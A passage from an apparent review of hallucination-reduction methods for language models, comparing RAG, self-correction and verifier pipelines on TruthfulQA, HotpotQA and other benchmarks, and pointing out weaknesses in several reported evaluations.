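| Llama-2-7B | 60.7% | 63.4% | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.7% | 61.1% | 70.8% | 65.5% |
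| Mistral-7B | 67.7% | 63.2% | 67.9% | 65.0% |

With GPT-3.5, RAG alone added 8.9 points, RAC alone added 3.6, and the two together added 12.1, nearly the sum of their separate gains. The other three models did better with RAC alone than with both.

The TruthfulQA results are less solid than the biography ones. The two Llama models have identical starting scores on all three measures, which looks like a copying error. Llama-2-7B also ends with a higher score than GPT-3.5, a much stronger model, so the scores may depend on phrasing as well as truth. The reported gains for Llama-3 and Mistral come from having GPT-3.5 correct their drafts. When these models corrected their own drafts, their scores fell, with or without RAG.

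Other correctors undid some of RAG's benefit, as RARR and CRITIC had on the biographies. GPT-3.5 with RAG scored 67.2% on TruthfulQA, but its score fell to 63.3% when RARR was added, 61.8% with CRITIC and 55.7% with EVER.

Errors that remain after RAG may also be hard to fix without deleting the claim. In Mulakkayala and colleagues' study of RAG answers, the checker flagged 3,014 claims. The version of the system that tried to rewrite each one produced an acceptable rewrite for only 913. It replaced another 459 with text from the source and deleted the remaining 1,642.

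A check can also come between retrieval and the answer. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) reports an experiment on HotpotQA in which a model condensed the retrieved passages and a verifier then edited or deleted doubtful sentences before another model answered. The edits lowered the word-overlap score from 0.499 to 0.440 when Qwen2.5 wrote the answers, but raised it from 0.480 to 0.578 when Qwen3.5 did. Tagging the doubtful sentences instead of editing them gave lower scores with both models. Operators may therefore have to retest the verifier when they change the answering model.

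Tie and colleagues report that passing an answer through a document-based method and then a memory-based one raised accuracy on GPQA and competition maths but took more computation. Some of the gain could come from the extra attempts, and the GPQA result has the same problem with its starting score. Another combined system, in *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (2025), gave the verifying model the question, the draft, retrieved documents and the correct answer from the test set. Its results therefore don't show how well the combination would work for a user, who has no correct answer to supply.
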